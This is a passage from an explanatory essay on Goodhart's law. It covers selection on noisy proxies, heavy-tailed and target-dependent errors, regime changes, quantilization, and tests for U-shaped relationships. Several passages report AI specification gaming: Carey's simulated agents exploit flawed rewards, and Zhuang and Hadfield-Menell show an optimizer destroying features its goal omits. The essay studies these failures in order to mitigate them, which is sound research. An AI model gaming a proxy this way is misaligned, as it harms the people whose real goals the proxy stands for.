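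*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers a target and an error whose tails both shrink like exp(−xᶜ). If c is above 1, a high total of the two usually contains a good amount of each, but if c is below 1, it consists almost entirely of one or the other. The border, c = 1, is an exponential tail. If the target instead has a much heavier tail than the error, a high total consists almost entirely of the target.

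The exam with gross errors meets the condition for unlimited gains, because even its widest errors are normally distributed. But average ability falls as the cut-off rises from 2.5 to about 6, and it does not return to 1.63 until the cut-off reaches about 164. A theorem about the limit can therefore be misleading about scores that occur in practice.

When error is independent of ability, selecting on a proxy can waste effort, but on average it cannot do worse than picking at random. Applicants with a given amount of luck, c, clear the cut-off t if their ability is at least t − c. Because luck is independent of ability, those who clear it are on average at least as able as the whole applicant pool. This is true for every amount of luck, so it is true of all the people above the cut-off together.

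The guarantee covers everyone above a cut-off as a group, so independent error cannot push that group's average ability below the baseline. It can do so at a single score. Suppose a clerk adds exactly ten points to one score in a hundred, and luck is otherwise ordinary. Almost everyone who scores 9 is then a below-average applicant who received the extra ten points, and their average ability is −0.64.

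### How selective to be

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) ask a slightly different question about what happens to the correlation between proxy and target among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak when that correlation goes to zero and strong when it becomes negative.

With a normal target and normal error, the correlation fades extremely slowly. With a target spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponential error, the correlation is exactly zero beyond some cut-off, and the average target stays level from there. Random error alone produces this plateau, even though it looks like saturation. With the same target and a power-law error, the average target rises, then falls sharply and returns to its value without selection.

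The negative correlation in that last example arises because weaker cases need larger errors to clear the cut-off. With power-law errors, the larger the error a case needs, the further past the cut-off it tends to land. Among the cases that clear it, the weaker ones therefore tend to score higher.

From such cases El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a warning about selectivity. If the correlation between proxy and target is ρ, they suggest that it can be counter-productive to select a smaller fraction than:

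α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

The reported limit is the top 49% at a correlation of 0.9 (the formula gives 48%) and the top 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures would rule out most selection that people actually do, but they depend heavily on the tails, so a correlation alone does not show how far selection can safely go. The original exam had a correlation of 0.8, so under the formula the university could reject only the bottom quarter, although with normal errors raising the cut-off always raises the average ability of those admitted. With gross errors the correlation is about 0.63 and the formula gives more than 100%, which would rule out any selection at all, yet the best cut-off admits the top 2.7%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give an example where selection goes wrong much later than the formula suggests, at about the top one in four million.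 In that example both target and error follow power laws, and the error has the thicker tail.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the outcomes into four classes using both the average target and the correlation. They call an outcome "strong" only when the average target falls to its lowest possible value. In the 2024 paper, a negative correlation among the top scorers is enough, so the same behaviour can be strong in one paper and weak in the other.

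| As the cut-off rises | Example | Class in the 2024 paper | Class in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy stays informative and the target rises to its maximum | Power laws, with the target's tail heavier | None | None |
| The correlation fades to zero but the target keeps rising | Normal target, normal error | Weak | Benign |
| The average target levels off | Target between 0 and 1, exponential error | Weak | Weak |
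| The average target rises, then falls back to the baseline | Target between 0 and 1, power-law error | Strong | Weak |
| The average target falls to its minimum | Larger errors where the target is low | Infinite, if there is no minimum | Strong |

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "strong" in the older sense, meaning that further selection lowers the average target. All these classes describe behaviour in the limit, so the newer scheme classifies the exam with gross errors as benign, even though a university that raised its cut-off from 2.5 to 5 would lose nine-tenths of its gain in average ability.

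### Why the direction matters

The hump appears because the error is part of the proxy. Suppose instead that the proxy is one of several things that make up the target:

G = bM + noise

If the noise averages zero at every value of M, then E[G|M] = bM, a straight line. This holds for any such noise, however heavy its tails.

Lewis's toy model of wealth works this way, with intelligence as the proxy. If one person in ten thousand also wins a lottery, regardless of intelligence, wealth has extreme outliers. But the lottery raises average wealth by the same amount at every level of intelligence, so the line shifts up and stays straight. In a small sample, one winner among a handful of very clever people could make the plotted averages jump, but a larger sample would smooth out the jump.

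In the exam with gross errors, the errors still average zero, so plotting average score against ability gives the same straight line with a slope of 1 as before. Only the plot of average ability against score has a hump, and this plot matters to the university because it must judge ability from the scores alone.

A single proxy can combine the two structures. If basketball ability rises by a fixed amount with each inch of true height, and everything else averages out, the relationship is a straight line however much players vary. But a scout who works from the clerk's database sees only recorded height, and average ability can fall at the top of that scale. The line is guaranteed to be straight if the noise is independent of M, but that is a strong assumption, and it fails for men like Robert Wadlow.

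### When errors depend on the target

The most serious objection to the theorems about cut-offs is that they assume error is independent of the target, when real errors usually depend on it. Suppose gross errors in the exam still affect 1% of applicants, with a standard deviation of 10, but now all fall on the weakest 1%, perhaps because nobody can read their handwriting. The errors still average zero for everyone, since the markers are as likely to guess too low as too high. But average ability among applicants who score above 5 is now about −2.6, compared with 0.15 when gross errors struck at random, so the university would do far better to choose applicants by lottery.

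El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the harm from rare large errors can be unlimited. In their construction, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the target, but its tail is thicker where the target is lower. Selecting harder on the proxy then drives the average target value among those selected towards minus infinity. Checking the error's mean and variance at each value of the target would not reveal the problem.

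Dependence between the target and the error is not always harmful. In one example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the two are jointly normal and correlated, and the average target keeps growing in proportion to the cut-off as long as the target varies more than the error. In another, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger where the target is small. The average target then falls to its minimum as the cut-off rises, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, contrary to the usual lesson that lighter tails are safer.

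Kwa and colleagues give a stranger example. Ability is normal with a variance of 1. People with an ability between −1 and 1 are measured with an error that has a variance of 4, and everyone else is measured perfectly. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of ability. If everyone had errors with a variance of 4, selecting harder would raise the average ability of those selected without limit. Here it does not, because very high scores come almost entirely from ordinary people with a lot of luck. The paper says average ability tends to 0 as the cut-off rises, but the limit should be 1, because people at the upper edge of the ordinary range need the least luck to clear a high cut-off. The paper's conclusion still holds, since average ability does not keep rising with harder selection.

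Kwa and colleagues concede that independence "seems to be violated in practice". Earlier experiments found that hard selection on learned reward models, which predict human ratings, lowered the target. Kwa and colleagues use dependence to explain how this could happen even though the scores of the models they tested looked light-tailed. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggests that dependence is likely when people rate plans, because ambitious plans vary more in quality and are harder to judge. Dependence can also help, since people can check a formal proof reliably however good it is.

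A commenter on that post goes further and doubts that independent noise captures the main worry. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with more lifelike replicas than people. This is an example of extremal Goodhart and has little to do with heavy tails.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a milder failure, in which an algorithm recommends content to a user and the measure of the user's satisfaction underestimates how addictive the content is. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the user's actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measure scored 986 on actual satisfaction, while the best version scored 56,539. They do not consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real systems, and they acknowledge that their theorems do not strictly apply when the target and the error depend on each other.

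*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges that splitting a proxy M into a target G and an error e may be artificial. Anyone can define e as M − G, so M = G + e holds even when the curve relating M to G saturates or reverses. The equation rules something out only when combined with an assumption about e, such as independence from G. Without such an assumption, an error that depends on G and a changed relationship between M and G can describe the same data.

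## How the relationship itself can change

The highest scorers can fall short of their predicted target values on average, even without measurement error. Suppose the university now cares about how well its students will do in research, and its exam measures exam skill perfectly. The university could still expect too much of applicants with very high scores, because exam skill may help research a great deal among ordinary applicants and hardly at all among extraordinary ones.

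M is the score in standard deviations from the average. One standard deviation on the original exam was 1.25 points, so its straight line, which rose by 0.64 per point, becomes 0.8M. Individuals still scatter around the average for their score with a standard deviation of 0.6. The table compares the line 0.8M with three curves that could replace it.

| Score (M) | Constant relationship | Saturation | Reversal | Regime change at M = 3 |
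|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.49 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.06 | 1.86 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 2.50 | 1.92 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 4.80 | 3.07 | 0.48 | 2.80 |

About 95% of applicants score between −2 and 2, where the four averages differ by at most 0.16, roughly a quarter of the scatter. At a score of 6, they range from 0.48 to 4.80.

### Saturation

Under saturation, each step up in the proxy brings less of the target than the step before. The table uses this formula:

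E[G|M] = 4M / √(25 + M²)

When M is small, the square root is close to 5 and the curve is close to the straight line 0.8M. When M is large, the square root is close to M, so the curve approaches 4 but never reaches it. Research might work like this if following a difficult subject takes a certain quickness, and success beyond that depends on patience and judgement. Someone who has seen only scores up to 2 would have little reason to suspect a ceiling, because the average at the top would be only 0.11 below the line.

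Selecting harder does no harm here, but the gain soon becomes too small to be worth the effort. Moving from a score of 3 to 4 raises the average by 0.44, while moving from 9 to 10 raises it by only 0.08. An applicant who scores 6 is better than one who scores 5 about 61% of the time, compared with 83% for the straight-line relationship. If the university knows nothing else, it should still prefer the higher score, but a good reference letter could easily outweigh the difference.

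### Reversal

Under a reversal the curve turns down. The example in the table is a cubic:

E[G|M] = 0.8M − 0.02M³

The subtracted term is only 0.02 at M = 1. At M = 2 it is 0.16, which leaves an average of 1.44 instead of 1.6. It grows with the cube of the score, so it eventually overtakes the gain from the first term. The curve peaks at 1.95 near M = 3.65 and is down to 0.48 at M = 6. On the straight line an applicant at 6 would average 4.8, which is more than seven times the scatter higher, so bad luck cannot account for the gap. (The formula also makes the very lowest scorers better than the merely low ones. That is an accident of using a cubic and not a serious claim about exams.)

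The change in the relationship is hard to detect in the observed range. A straight line fitted to applicants scoring between −2 and 2 has a slope of 0.76 and stays within 0.09 of the true average. Over the whole population, the correlation between score and target is 0.78, compared with 0.80 for the constant relationship, because only about 13 applicants in 100,000 score past the peak.

Selecting harder raises the average target at first and then lowers it. If the university admits only its highest scorer, that person's average target is 1.1 in a pool of ten, 1.9 in a pool of a thousand and 1.6 in a pool of a million. On the straight line the figures were 1.2, 2.6 and 3.9. If the university instead admits everyone above a cut-off, their average target is highest, at 1.93, when the cut-off is near 3.4, and falls to 1.35 when it is 5. A cut-off above about 6.2 admits a group that is worse than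 a random draw from all applicants, which cannot happen when the errors are independent of the target.

The exam with gross errors also had a hump, but there the university could have caught most of the bad scores by setting a second exam. With this reversal, a second exam would only confirm that the applicant really does score 6, and the applicant would still be a poor choice.

### One rule learned too simply, or two rules

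The remaining column of the table has a different rule beyond a certain point:

E[G|M] = 0.8M if M ≤ 3, and 0.8M − 2 if M > 3

The relationship could change in this way if everyone who scores above 3 has had coaching that adds 2.5 to the score and nothing to research performance. Selecting people with higher scores raises average research performance along the original straight line until the score reaches 3, where the average is 2.4. Just above 3, the average drops by 2, then rises again at the old rate. It does not return to 2.4 until the score reaches 5.5.

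Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart along these lines. In model insufficiency, one rule holds everywhere, but people have learned a simplified version that is accurate only where they learned it, perhaps because they had too few observations or wanted a simpler measure. In the cubic, for example, the second term is 2.5% of the first at M = 1, 10% at M = 2 and 90% at M = 6, so dropping it causes a small error among ordinary applicants and a very large one at the top. Machine learning researchers call this underfitting. Overfitting, in which a model is complicated enough to fit the accidents of its data, can fail in the same way, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* counts many cases of it as extremal Goodhart.

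In a regime change, the relationship is different beyond some value, even if people have correctly learned the one that holds in the observed region. Manheim and Garrabrant write the target as M + x up to a boundary and M + y above it. The coaching example has the same form, with a slope of 0.8.

The relationship can change because of the measuring instrument. A device for measuring wind speed may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the relationship between measured speed and wind damage changes at the top of its scale. Suppose a device records a wind of 60 metres per second as 50. The force of wind grows with the square of its speed, so the storm hits with 44% more force than the record implies. Here the extreme readings come with more damage than expected, though in other cases a change in the relationship can mean less of the target than expected.

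In the other example, the relationship between wind speed and height changes. Near the ground, friction slows the air, and wind speed follows one relationship with height. It follows a different one above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. An engineer who used height as a proxy for wind speed, and knew the lower relationship perfectly, would still predict wind speed incorrectly above that layer.

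Under model insufficiency, the same rule applies inside and outside the observed range, so a large or precise enough sample can reveal the curvature. Manheim and Garrabrant caution, however, that a limited range often makes the exact form hard to find. If the regime changes only beyond the data, no sample from the observed range can reveal the change, however large. Applicants who score below 3 look the same whether or not a coaching school exists. Detecting the change requires cases from above the boundary or knowledge from elsewhere, such as the instrument's specifications or, for Robert Wadlow's height, his medical history.

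Even with data from both sides of a possible break, a smooth curve that bends sharply can be hard to tell from a break when observations are few. Whether the relationship is described as breaking also depends on how much the observer knows. For example, someone who adds coaching as a second variable can describe every applicant with a single rule.

Manheim and Garrabrant also blur the line between a changing relationship and random error when they discuss overlooked causes, which are things other than the target that affect the proxy. If an overlooked cause's effect has the same distribution as the assumed error, it only makes regressional Goodhart worse. If the distribution is different, they count the case as model insufficiency, a form of extremal Goodhart. By that test, a university that assumed luck was normally distributed but encountered rare gross errors has suffered extremal Goodhart,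 although Thomas and Kwa discussed heavy-tailed errors as regressional Goodhart.

### When the extremes run into a limit

A reversal can come from a limit on which combinations of proxy and target are possible, even without a harmful cause such as disease or eating too much sugar.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates this with a cloud of points. Proxy and target follow a joint normal distribution, except that no point can lie outside a large circle around the centre. If someone draws a few points and keeps the one with the highest proxy value, a larger draw at first brings more of both. With an enormous draw, the winning point lies near the far right edge of the circle, where the target is about zero, the same as for an average point. (The post puts the proxy value there at n, but a circle defined by U² + V² < n ends at √n.)

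With a correlation of 0.8 and a radius of 4, the circle removes only about three points in a thousand and lowers the correlation to 0.79. The average target follows the line 0.8M closely up to M = 2, peaks at about 2.1 near M = 2.9, then drops to 1.7 at M = 3.5, 0.75 at M = 3.9 and 0 at M = 4. At M = 3.9 the line would put the average at 3.12, but a point there must have a target of at most 0.89 to be inside the circle. The boundary therefore determines which point wins at the end, although the correlation does early on.

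Limits like this arise whenever two good things draw on one budget. Suppose a student has ten free hours a week. She spends x hours on topics the exam covers and y hours on everything else that makes a good researcher, and her promise is:

G = √x + √y, with x + y at most 10

Because of the square roots, the first hour on either activity is worth more than the tenth. The university sees only x, so x is the proxy.

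| Exam hours (x) | Other hours (y) | Promise (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

She starts with six idle hours, so she can raise x from 2 to 8 without cutting other work, and G rises from 2.83 to 4.24. After that, the next hour of exam work adds 0.17 to G but replaces an hour of other work that contributed 0.41. By x = 10 she has no hours left for y. Someone who had observed students between x = 2 and x = 8 would have extrapolated to a G of 4.58 at x = 10.

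The curve of G against x changed at 8, where the budget became tight, but the formula for G stayed the same and there were no errors. Someone who plots G against x alone sees a change in regime, though the formula and the budget together explain the whole curve.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. The person gives a machine a goal that includes only some of them. If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could reduce that feature further, use the freed resources to increase a feature in its goal, and score higher.

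They remark that this result is not surprising and that the final state need not be bad. The student, for example, ends at 3.16, which is worse than the 4.24 she passed on the way but better than the 2.83 where she began. A student who started with the best possible division, five hours each and a promise of 4.47, would only have lost promise.

Their main theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee a loss, whichever features the goal mentions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one unmentioned feature can fall very low. For any given level, the value of the world then ends below it if that feature's floor is low enough. Diminishing returns can meet the first condition if the value of a little more of each feature, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as the feature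 grows. The student's loss is limited because hours cannot go below zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The system's goal includes only revenue and engagement, which are the easiest to measure. An even split would give each feature 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes the sum of revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1. Since the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, total value first rises and then falls below its starting point. The example doesn't show the unlimited losses of the theorem, because the squares of negative amounts also count toward the limit,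 so pushing diversity or well-being below zero would not help the system increase revenue or engagement.

### Moderate values instead of maximal ones

When the relationship may change, choosing the option with the highest proxy value is no longer safe. *Goodhart Taxonomy* advises choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that the option falls in a drastically different domain from the one where people learned the relationship.

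Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two more specific remedies. One is to forbid the machine to change the features its goal leaves out. For the student, this means holding y at 2, so that x stops at 8 and G at 4.24. But a real system would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The other is to revise the goal along the way. At x = 8 another hour is worth more in y than in x, so the university should start to reward y and stop when another hour is worth the same in either, at five hours each. This works only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise its goal. A machine that may be wasteful could destroy a great deal of an unmentioned feature for a tiny gain, so the best guarantee is then to switch it off at once.

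A third remedy, quantilization, can be used without knowing what the proxy omits. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a 2016 paper, when she was a research fellow at MIRI. As MIRI explains, the method starts from a familiar distribution of options, such as the actions a person would likely take. It ranks them by the proxy and chooses one at random from the top fraction, say the top 10%, instead of taking the maximum. If the fraction is 100%, the method imitates the starting distribution, and as the fraction shrinks towards zero, it approaches maximization.

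The university could do the same by picking an applicant at random from the top 10% of scorers. The next table shows the average target for the straight line and the cubic.

| Choice | If the relationship is constant | If it reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Random applicant | 0 | 0 |
| Random draw from the top 10% | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| Random draw from the top 1% | 2.13 | 1.74 |
| Highest of a million | 3.89 | 1.57 |
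| An applicant at M = 6 (about the best of a billion) | 4.80 | 0.48 |

If the relationship is constant after all, quantilizing by drawing from the top 1% gives up 45% of what the best of a million would have brought. If the curve reverses, the draw does slightly better than that applicant and much better than an applicant at 6. On average, the draw is a better choice than the applicant at 6 only if the university thinks this reversal is at least 68% likely. If the curve instead fell to −20 at a score of 6 and was otherwise much the same, a probability of about 11% would be enough. The case for quantilization therefore depends on how bad the extreme could be as well as on how likely the relationship is to change.

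Taylor's guarantee does not require estimating any of those things. A draw from the top 10% makes each option at most ten times as likely as it was in the starting distribution. If some options carry a hidden loss, the expected loss is at most ten times that of a draw from the starting distribution, and for the top 1% at most a hundred times. Taylor shows that no other strategy with the same limit on expected loss does better on the proxy. For the cubic, the hidden loss is the amount by which the line 0.8M overstates the target. It averages 0.016 across all applicants, so the guarantee caps the average at 0.16 for the top 10% and 1.6 for the top 1%. The actual averages are about 0.13 and 0.39.

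In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) works out which strategy has the best worst case when human demonstrations are reasonably good. Quantilization is best only if the proxy can overstate the true value by any amount but understate it by a limited amount. If the possible overstatement is limited, either plain maximization or plain imitation is better. If neither is limited, only imitation guarantees anything.

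Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. Systems that maximized the proxy failed in all three. A car rewarded for moving right stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely. Quantilizers beat the maximizers in every task, but their results against imitation were mixed. The quantilizer that copied the top 1% of demonstrations clearly beat imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. Carey's summary that quantilization "outperforms baselines" therefore holds for maximization but not generally for imitation. The tests were small, with five training runs per setting and, for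 two of the tasks, demonstrations that Carey and a student volunteer recorded by hand.

MIRI reports further weaknesses from Taylor's own analysis. Quantilizers depend heavily on the starting distribution, since the top 1% of reckless options is still reckless. They also behave poorly when ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad results, because limiting the increase in ordinary risks to a hundredfold then gives no protection. Repeated decisions are another problem, because the increases multiply. Two draws from the top 10% can make a particular pair of actions a hundred times as likely as before, and ten draws can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely.

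The natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a generative model, a system that has learned to produce typical examples of something, and condition it on a high proxy value. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this has little advantage over the generative model alone, because a quantilizer is more dangerous to the extent that it is more powerful. It also takes a lot of computation, since finding the top 1% by sampling means producing about a hundred options for each one used. The table supports part of this argument. On the constant line, narrowing the draw from the top 10% to the top 1% raises the average target by about half, but makes the guaranteed limit on hidden cost ten times as loose.

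## How to tell the mechanisms apart

Scatter, gross errors and a changed relationship can all produce the same list of disappointing top scorers. The shape of the averages in data already collected is the weakest evidence for telling them apart. Formal tests for a reversal are somewhat stronger. Measuring the extreme cases a second time is stronger still, and collecting new cases at the extreme gives the strongest evidence of the four.

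### Average the target within bands of the proxy

The correlation among top scorers falls even under a constant relationship, so it is better to start by dividing the proxy into bands, averaging the target within each, and checking how fast the averages rise from one band to the next. The table does this for the university that selects future researchers by exam score, using a constant relationship, 0.8M, and one that reverses, 0.8M − 0.02M³.

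| Score band | Applicants in 10,000 | Average target, constant | Average target, reversal | Rise per point from the band below, constant | Rise per point from the band below, reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 3,413 | 0.37 | 0.36 | | |
| 1 to 2 | 1,359 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 2 to 3 | 214 | 1.85 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Above 3 | 13 | 2.63 | 1.90 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

If the relationship reverses, the rise slows well before the curve turns down at 3.65, so a reversal partly shows in the averages before that point. But the averages are noisy in the top bands. With 1,000 applicants, the band from 2 to 3 holds about 21 people, and its average has a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of 0.14. The two relationships differ by only 0.26 in that band, and the band above it holds one person.

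### Why a significant squared term is not enough

To test for a reversal, researchers usually fit a quadratic, y = a + bx + cx², and check whether c is significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce an estimate so far from zero. A negative c means that the fitted curve bends downwards, but the data may only level off, because a quadratic that flattens must eventually turn down.

A quadratic fit can show a peak where the true relationship has none. For example, log(x) always rises, though more and more slowly. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best-fitting quadratic peaks at 80 and then falls. More data makes this false peak look more certain.

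*Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges* (Nelson and Simonsohn, 2014) traces the problem to the way a regression fits the points as closely as possible, whatever shape that implies. *Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) examines a study of 188 workers, which reported that creativity, as rated by their supervisors, was highest at moderate use of AI. On the seven-point scale of AI use, 38% of the workers were between 1 and 2 and fewer than 10% between 6 and 7. Creativity rose steeply among the many light users, which made the fitted quadratic bend and turn downwards among the few heavy users. When Simonsohn dropped the light users, the downturn among the heavy users disappeared, although he had not changed their data.

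### Lind and Mehlum's test

The economists Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2010, proposed a stricter test. For an inverted U it runs as follows:

1. Fit the quadratic. Its slope at any value of x is b + 2cx.
2. Choose an interval, normally from the lowest to the highest x in the data.
3. Calculate the slope at both ends, with its standard error.
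4. Test whether the slope is positive at the low end and, separately, whether it is negative at the high end.
5. Accept the inverted U only if both tests succeed.

At the 5% level this is the same as asking whether the 90% confidence interval for the peak lies wholly inside the data.

Their worked example is the Kuznets curve, the idea that inequality first rises and then falls as countries grow richer. With 232 observations from 29 countries, the coefficients b and c were each nearly three standard errors from zero, which most researchers would have accepted as strong evidence. The slope was 8.15 at the poorest end and −4.33 at the richest, where it was only 1.85 standard errors below zero. The test still supported an inverted U, with a p-value of about 0.03, but the evidence was weaker than the usual method implied.

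The test catches peaks that lie too near the edge of the data, but not a wrong formula. When the true curve is logarithmic, the fitted quadratic rises steeply at the low end and falls at the high end, so with enough data the test finds a reversal that does not exist. Simonsohn (2017) makes this objection in the blog post *Two-lines* and calls the assumption that the true curve is quadratic untestable. Lind and Mehlum allow other formulas, but the researcher has to pick the right one beforehand.

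### Simonsohn's two lines

Simonsohn (2018), in *Two Lines*, tests for a reversal without choosing a formula for the curve. He fits one straight line to the low values of x and another to the high values, and accepts a reversal only if the slopes have opposite signs and both are significant. The lines don't have to fit the curve well, because a regression line estimates the average slope over its range, whatever the curve's shape.

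The difficulty is where to divide the data. Simonsohn's own program, *Two-Lines Test of U-Shapes*, proceeds like this for an inverted U:

1. Fit a flexible smooth curve to all the data.
2. Within the middle 80% of the x values, find the curve's highest point.
3. Mark as "flat" every x in that middle part where the curve comes within one standard error of the highest point.
4. Break the data at the median of the flat stretch, fit the two lines, and divide each slope by its standard error to get its z-score.
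5. Move the break towards the stronger line, so that the weaker one gains data. If the z-scores are 9 and 3, the break moves from the median of the flat stretch to its 25th percentile.
6. Fit both lines again and test them.

Simonsohn calls the fifth step the Robin Hood procedure. He does not force the two lines to meet at the break, because then each slope would also depend on data from the other side. An early version could report false reversals when the noise was larger in one part of the data than in the other. Yair Heller found a case where this happened about 20% of the time, and Simonsohn corrected the problem with standard errors that allow for uneven noise.

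The two-lines test can still miss a reversal at the far end. Its break falls in the middle 80% of the data, but the university's cubic turns down at 3.65, far above the 90th percentile of 1.28. Even if the break fell at 1.28, the second line would rise by about 0.54 per point, because nearly all the applicants above the break are still on the rising part of the curve. The test would therefore find no reversal even with a billion applicants. A negative result means that the target does not fall, on average, over the upper part of the data, but the target could still fall among the top one in ten thousand.

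### Measure the extreme cases again

A hump in the averages, even a real one, may come from gross errors in the proxy or from a relationship that changes at the extremes. A second measurement distinguishes the two causes.

In the exam where one score in a hundred contains a gross error, about 77 of every 100 applicants who score 5 have a gross error in their score. The average ability of these 77 is close to zero, so most of them score near zero on a second exam. The other 23 have an average ability of 3.2. If the university keeps only those who score at least 1.8 on the second exam, it keeps about 21 of the 23 and six of the 77. The group's average ability rises from 0.78 to about 2.9, close to the 3.2 it would be without gross errors, and the hump largely disappears.

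If the relationship itself reverses, a second exam gives about the same scores, and the hump stays. Similarly, measuring everyone in the database of heights again would correct the clerk's typing mistakes but leave Robert Wadlow at 8 ft 11 in.

The second measurement's errors have to be independent of the first's. Coaching that raises an applicant's score on one exam will also raise it on a second exam of the same kind, so the error repeats and looks like a changed relationship. An interview or a research task, which the coaching does not cover, would reveal the error.

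### Why the observed range often cannot decide

Suppose the university has ordinary applicants whose research it can measure, and it wants to know whether the reversal is real. The best it can do is to fit a line plus a cubic term and test that term. With normally distributed scores and a scatter of 0.6, the standard error of the cubic coefficient is:

0.6 / √(6n)

Here n is the number of applicants, and 6 is the variance left in M³ after subtracting its best straight-line fit on M. The true coefficient is −0.02. With 100 applicants the standard error is 0.0245, so the expected z-score is about 0.8 in size, below the 1.96 usually required for significance. An 80% chance of reaching significance requires an expected z-score of about 2.8 in size, which takes roughly 1,200 applicants.

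This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the university already knows the form of the curve. It also depends on the roughly 54 of the 1,200 applicants who score outside the range from −2 to 2. Without them, the university would need about 8,100 applicants for the same chance. Most studies with a few hundred cases therefore cannot distinguish a constant relationship from this reversal, so their failure to find curvature is weak evidence that there is none.

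### Go to the extreme

Extreme cases are far more informative than ordinary ones. A sample of 32 applicants, eight at each of the scores −4, −2, 2 and 4, would give the university about the same chance of detecting the cubic term as 1,200 chosen at random. If it only wants to check the top, four applicants at a score of 4 may be enough. A line fitted to applicants between −2 and 2 predicts an average of 3.05 for them, whereas the reversal predicts 1.92, a gap of nearly four standard errors.

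Only about one applicant in 32,000 scores 4 or more, so finding four such applicants takes about 126,000 exam scores. This is feasible when the proxy is easy to measure, even if the target is not, because the university can score everyone and follow the research careers of only a selected few. New extreme cases can also reveal a change in the relationship that occurs only beyond the range of the old data.

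An experimenter may be able to set the proxy instead of searching for high values. Random assignment then ensures that the people at the top do not differ from the rest in some other way, as they often do when researchers only observe who takes more of a drug. But this shows only what happens when someone changes the proxy. If the university coached randomly chosen applicants until they scored 4, their research might not improve at all, and applicants who reached 4 unaided could still be the best. The experiment suits a drug dose, which a doctor sets, better than an exam used to pick people.

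### Artefacts of measurement

A straight relationship can look like saturation if the target's scale has a ceiling. Suppose the university rates research on a scale that stops at 3, and the true averages follow 0.8M. The recorded averages at scores of 3, 4 and 5 are then 2.35, 2.85 and 2.99 instead of 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The same happens when an instrument that records the target cannot read above some limit, and it may also happen in happiness surveys with a top answer. A ceiling makes cases pile up at the maximum. In this example, 63% of applicants who score 4 and 95% of those who score 5 receive the top rating. There is no reason to expect genuine saturation to compress the scatter in this way.

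An upper limit on the instrument that measures the proxy has the opposite effect. The instrument records the same top value for cases with very different true proxy values, so the target seems to jump at that value.

Error in the proxy can also make a sharp bend look gradual. Suppose research rises one for one with ability up to an ability of 2 and is flat after that, and the university has only the original exam scores, with their usual amount of luck. Average research at scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 is then 1.25, 1.72, 1.94 and 1.99. The bend becomes a gentle curve because people with the same score have abilities on both sides of it. A sudden drop blurs in the same way. A smooth plot is therefore no evidence that the underlying change is gradual, and a more accurate proxy would make the bend or drop look sharper.

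### Can a team have too much talent?

A dispute about sports teams shows how much a conclusion can depend on a few cases. In *The Too-Much-Talent Effect*, Swaab, Schaerer and colleagues (2014) proposed that adding star players helps a team only up to a point, after which the players compete for status and coordinate badly. They expected this in football and basketball, where players depend on each other, but not in baseball.

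The basketball data covered 297 team-seasons over ten NBA seasons. The proxy was the share of a team's players in the top third of the league by estimated wins added, which estimates how many more games a team wins with a player than with a replacement. The target was the share of games won. The football data had 415 observations of national teams in two World Cup qualifying periods, with the share of players at elite clubs as the proxy and FIFA ranking points as the target. In both sports the squared term was negative and significant, and the fitted curves turned down. In baseball, with 300 team-seasons, the curve never turned down.

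Swaab and colleagues also proposed poor coordination as a mechanism. They reported that basketball teams with very many top players did worse on a combined measure of assists, shooting accuracy and defensive rebounds. But their evidence for that downturn was another squared term in a regression.

When Nelson and Simonsohn contacted Swaab's team about the method, the team proposed running an early version of the two-lines test on all three of its data sets. This version split the data at the quadratic's peak. The second slope was negative in basketball (p = 0.026) but not significant in football (p = 0.53). Simonsohn later compared ways of choosing the split and found that this one had the least power.

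*Never too much* (Gula, Vaci, Alexandrowicz and Bilalić, 2021) rebuilt the basketball data, applied the Robin Hood version, and then did the same with data from 64 seasons.

| | 10 seasons | 64 seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Team-seasons | 297 | 1,417 |
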